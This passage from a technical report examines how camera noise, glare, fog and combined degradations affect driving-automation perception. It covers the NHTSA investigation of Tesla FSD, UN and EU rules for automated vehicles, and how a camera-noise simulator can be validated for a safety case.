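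NHTSA's investigation started with four crash reports and had grown to nine crashes, one of them fatal, by the time NHTSA closed its first stage on 18 March 2026. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists glare and airborne obscurants among the conditions that significantly reduce the cameras' performance. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD either did not detect that its vision was impaired or did not alert the driver until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each of them FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

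The suspected defect is in the degradation detection system, the software that should detect when the cameras' visibility is too poor. Robustness benchmarks rarely test this function. They measure how many objects a detector finds in a degraded image. A supervised system also has to detect the degradation early enough for a person to take over. Tesla told NHTSA that an update to this software might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it.

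Tesla has also said a technique it calls direct photon counting eliminates performance loss in glare. If this means the network receives raw sensor values instead of finished pictures, the technique could preserve detail that tone mapping would remove, but it could not restore detail where the sensor was saturated. In March, NHTSA did not know which vehicles had the update, so it later asked Tesla for a technical description and test results.

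The investigation is now an engineering analysis, a more thorough stage that covers about 3.2 million vehicles according to the opening document from NHTSA (2026), up from 2.4 million in the first stage. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, contained 24 numbered requests due by 12 August. NHTSA (2026) later extended the deadline to 23 September for a question about updates meant to reduce false detections and unnecessary braking in poor visibility. The analysis was still under way in mid-October, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026).

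Other problems can make a camera fail without adding random error. Dirt on the lens blocks the same part of every frame, so averaging frames doesn't help. Auto exposure may need several frames to adapt when a car leaves a tunnel, and a car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 10 metres in a third of a second.

Lamps that flicker too fast for people to see can vanish from an image. Suppose an LED traffic light is on for 2 milliseconds out of every 10. A 1-millisecond exposure that starts at a random moment will miss the light completely 70 per cent of the time. The traffic light then appears to be off, though the image can be sharp and almost free of noise. Tests that only add noise to images will not reveal such problems.

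### Whether the records can reveal noise as a cause

Neither NHTSA's report on the first stage nor its July letter mentions sensor noise. This doesn't show that noise was harmless, partly because of how NHTSA defines reduced visibility. The letter limits it to conditions that the vehicle cannot clear, and notes that headlights may clear darkness. A crash on a dark road in clear air might therefore not count, although noise is likely to be worst there. NHTSA also asks how far away FSD can detect and classify objects in clear, well-lit conditions and in fog, smoke and glare, but not in darkness.

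Crash evidence may also fail to preserve the sensor noise. NHTSA asks for video, vehicle logs and software versions, but does not specifically ask for raw images, gain, exposure time or sensor temperature. If the video comes from the image signal processor (ISP), denoising and compression have already altered the noise. Investigators can see fog or glare in such a video, but they can't tell how noisy the sensor's output was.

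Raw images from the seconds before a crash would allow a better test. Investigators could run the same software on the original frames and on denoised copies. If the software missed the vehicle in the originals but found it in most of the copies, noise would be a plausible cause. The test would still not be conclusive, because denoising also removes detail and changes contrast.

After a crash, it can be unclear whether the driving system was even on. On 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove into a closed section of motorway in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked police car. The driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving (FSD) on. According to Digital Trends, investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active or established that any camera limitation contributed to the crash.

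Public access to crash data is also limited. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, question how much the public can learn from redacted federal crash records. NHTSA believes that crashes may be missing from parts of the period it examined, because limits in Tesla's data and labelling prevented the company from identifying them consistently.

Even with complete records, nine crashes would be too few to rule out noise as a cause. If investigators examined nine randomly chosen crashes and found that noise contributed to none of them, it could still be responsible for up to 28 per cent of such crashes at 95 per cent confidence. NHTSA's nine are also not a random sample, because they were included in the investigation for involving glare, dust or similar conditions.

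The records don't give a failure rate for each condition either. NHTSA has asked Tesla for monthly mileage in each driving mode, which would help in calculating a crash rate per mile. But it has not asked how many of those miles the cars drove in fog or glare. Without that figure, nobody can calculate how much more often FSD fails in fog than in clear air.

### Why several mild degradations can defeat a system

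A system can pass separate tests for haze, low light and heat and still fail when they occur together. Suppose a pedestrian stands in front of a brighter wall. A pixel imaging the wall collects 100 electrons and one imaging the pedestrian collects 60, with a read noise of 3 electrons. Visibility can be measured as the difference between the two signals divided by the noise of a wall pixel. Suppose the detector needs this ratio to be at least 1.5.

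In the table, haze halves the difference without changing the wall's brightness, low light means a quarter of the original light, and a hot sensor adds 54 electrons of dark current.

| Conditions | Difference, electrons | Noise, electrons | Ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three | 40 | 10.4 | 3.8 | found |
| Haze | 20 | 10.4 | 1.9 | found |
| Low light | 10 | 5.8 | 1.7 | found |
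| Hot sensor | 40 | 12.8 | 3.1 | found |
| Haze and hot sensor | 20 | 12.8 | 1.6 | found |
| Low light and hot sensor | 10 | 9.4 | 1.1 | missed |
| Haze and low light | 5 | 5.8 | 0.9 | missed |
| All three | 5 | 9.4 | 0.5 | missed |

The detector passes every test with a single degradation but fails three of the four combinations. Haze always halves the ratio, so it does the most harm when little margin remains. A hot sensor lowers the ratio by 18 per cent in good light but by 38 per cent in low light, because the same extra variance is added to a much smaller variance. Real detectors don't have such a sharp threshold, but different degradations can still combine to use up their limited margin.

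To measure this effect, a developer needs images with neither degradation, with each one alone and with both. Suppose a detector misses 2 per cent of pedestrians in clear, well-lit images, 4 per cent in haze, 5 per cent in low light and 25 per cent in both. If the effects simply added up, the detector would miss 7 per cent in both. The other 18 percentage points come from the combination, so separate tests would not reveal them. Baek and colleagues photographed printed pictures, which changed several conditions at once, but they did not include the intermediate steps needed to separate the effects.

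Testing every combination of corruptions with real cameras quickly becomes impractical. ImageNet-C's fifteen corruptions at five levels give 75 tests with one corruption, 2,625 with two and 56,875 with three. A computer can run most of these overnight, so simulation is useful for finding the combinations worth photographing. The developer has to add haze before sensor noise, because haze added afterwards would weaken the noise along with the scene.

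Conditions can also occur together more often than their separate frequencies suggest. If 30 per cent of driving takes place in the dark and 10 per cent in rain, 3 per cent would be both dark and rainy if the two were independent. In a place where it rains mostly on winter evenings, the true share could be twice that. A claim about deployed performance based on separate test results would then underestimate the failure rate, even if each result were exact.

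### What the UN and EU rules ask for

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum for vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for vehicles that drive themselves without human supervision. Manufacturers must show through simulation, track tests and trials on real roads that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*. Virtual test tools must meet credibility criteria. After approval, manufacturers must keep monitoring and reporting how the vehicles perform.

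The new rules come in two parallel texts. One is a UN Regulation for type approval, in which an authority approves a vehicle type before it goes on sale. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists it as Regulation 185 in its record of the adoption. The other is a global technical regulation, which also suits countries with other certification systems, such as the United States. Regulation 185 will probably not take effect before early 2027, because the 1958 agreement behind UN Regulations normally gives countries six months to object. UN News, however, expected the new rules to take effect about a month after adoption.

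The rules rely less on fixed tests with pass marks than on the manufacturer's safety management, in-service monitoring and safety case, which is an argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe. Japan's representative explained this to the forum in March, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The manufacturer must therefore decide how much camera noise to test and justify that choice.

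GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises a proposal of 10 June to add a paragraph to the draft technical regulation. The paragraph would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain, meaning the set of programs that together produce a simulated test. In April, the European Commission proposed an explanation of the rules for confirmatory tests, which assessors use to check manufacturers' claims. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, the Commission thinks assessors may run these tests virtually but should stay within what the toolchain can do.

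The June proposal would also require recording images for the seven seconds before and after an event. These recordings would help investigators recognise glare, fog or dirt, but would help much less with noise if they contain only compressed images.

Regulators have not settled every detail of virtual testing. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) includes guidance on simulation credibility, which the drafters planned to refine for a meeting in September. A separate group is working on general rules for virtual tests of vehicles and components. In May, its members had yet to agree on uncertainties, safety margins and credibility levels, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing* (2026). These details determine how much simulated evidence counts when it differs from real results.

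The European Union has had its own rules for fully automated vehicles since September 2022. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* applies to vehicles operating in a predefined area, on a predefined route between hubs, or in automated valet parking. It requires manufacturers to describe their test methods and tools, and it includes criteria for assessing results from virtual toolchains. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended it in March 2026.

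Its definitions don't name sensor noise, but noise can fall under either functional or operational safety. Functional safety concerns hazards from malfunctions, such as a failed sensor readout circuit. Operational safety concerns hazards that arise without a fault, such as a missed detection or the effects of fog, rain and sunlight. Ordinary noise in a dark scene belongs under operational safety because the camera is working as designed. A manufacturer who tests only ordinary noise has therefore covered operational hazards but not malfunctions.

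The regulation also defines unreasonable risk as a higher overall risk than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. A claim that a system meets this standard concerns its risk in deployment, so a miss rate under simulated noise can be only part of the evidence.

Systems with a supervising driver come under different rules. UNECE, the UN body that hosts the vehicle forum, has a regulation for driver control assistance systems, and that regulation has its own annex on the credibility of virtual toolchains.

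ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, covers hazards caused by the limits of a system's abilities rather than by a fault. Developers who follow it work to reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones. Noise simulation is well suited to the first task but poorly suited to the second, because it can only produce effects that somebody has programmed or recorded.

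Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be appropriately accurate and robust. Providers must state accuracy figures in the instructions for use, but the article doesn't require any particular noise test. The Act leaves most requirements for road vehicles to vehicle law, so Article 15 is more relevant to products such as cameras for biometric identification.

### What studies of driving simulators measure

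Credible simulation is in demand because road tests alone would take too long. Showing with statistical confidence that an automated vehicle causes no more deaths than human drivers would take hundreds of millions of kilometres of driving, according to *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*. The paper reviews 235 studies, selected from 4,195 publications, that measure or reduce the difference between simulated and real driving tests.

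Ninety-four per cent of the studies report some form of validation or measurement, but only 61 of them, or 26 per cent, use metrics from more than one family. The families are the match between simulated and real sensor data or perception, the behaviour of the driving system, the vehicle's movement, and safety outcomes. A study can validate its simulated images thoroughly without showing that a real car would brake at the same moment as the simulated one.

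The distinction matters for noise because the same miss rate can have very different consequences. Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second, its camera takes 30 frames per second, and its detector misses a pedestrian in 4 per cent of frames. If the misses are independent, the detector rarely misses the pedestrian for more than a frame or two in a row, and the car travels 0.7 metres per frame. If the misses instead come in one-second lapses, the car travels 20 metres during each lapse. Comparing miss rates per frame would not distinguish the two cases, even though the second could end in a crash.

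Even studies that use several kinds of metric don't necessarily show that a fault in the simulated images causes a wrong test verdict. To show that, researchers would have to change one part of the simulation, such as the noise, and see whether the verdict changes. A simulation with too little noise hides real failures and gives developers false confidence. If it has too much, as many benchmark pictures do, developers spend time on failures that the real camera would never cause.

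### A camera-noise simulator as an example

Suppose a manufacturer of driverless shuttles wants to use simulated noise in its safety case. Its engineers have validated the simulator only for the conditions in the earlier sample claim about camera X, which covered three new units at ISO 1600 to 3200 and 10 to 40 °C. The table compares those conditions with ones the shuttles will meet.

| Condition in service | Within the validated scope? |
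|---|---|
| Lit street, ISO 1600, sensor at 20 °C | yes |
| Unlit street, ISO 12,800 | no, the gain is too high |
| Dusk after a hot day, sensor at 55 °C | no, the sensor is too warm |
| Five-year-old camera with new hot pixels | no, the engineers tested only new units |
| Fog at night | no, the simulator contains no fog |
| Glare from oncoming headlights | no, the simulator contains no glare |

The manufacturer can still use the simulator for the first condition. For the others, it needs more measurements or a different kind of evidence, or it can restrict where and when the shuttles operate. If it restricts them, the shuttles must detect when they leave the permitted conditions. A limit on sensor temperature is easy to enforce with a thermometer, but a limit on fog depends on software like the degradation detection system that NHTSA is investigating.

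An assessor should also ask whether the program does what its documentation describes. A simple check is to simulate a uniform grey area and measure the standard deviation, which should be 5 electrons for a signal of 16 electrons and a read noise of 3. In Becker and colleagues' tests, the impulse noise operator left every picture unchanged, and this kind of check would have caught the error. The engineers should repeat the check after each software update, and confirm that the simulated ISP has the same version and settings as the one in the shuttle.

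How accurate the simulator must be depends on the claim it supports. If the safety case allows a miss rate of 5 per cent, both rates in the sample claim pass (4.0 per cent in simulation and 4.6 per cent in real captures). But the confidence interval for the difference reached 1.6 points, so the real rate could be as high as 5.6 per cent, even before allowing for sampling error in the simulated rate. A cautious assessor would ask for more real captures or a better detector.

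The manufacturer must then show how the miss rate affects the shuttle's behaviour. It could replay sequences with realistic noise, including defects that persist from frame to frame, and measure how late the shuttle brakes. Night tests on a closed track, with a dummy as the pedestrian, would show whether the real shuttle brakes equally late.

Once the shuttles are in service, the manufacturer could also use the monitoring that the UN rules require to keep the noise model up to date. It could record sensor temperature, gain and dark noise with every reported incident, and save a few raw frames at random times. The random frames would show how often the shuttles leave the simulator's validated range. If people labeled the pedestrians in these frames, the manufacturer could also measure real miss rates, including misses caused by dirt, glare and other effects that the simulator lacks.
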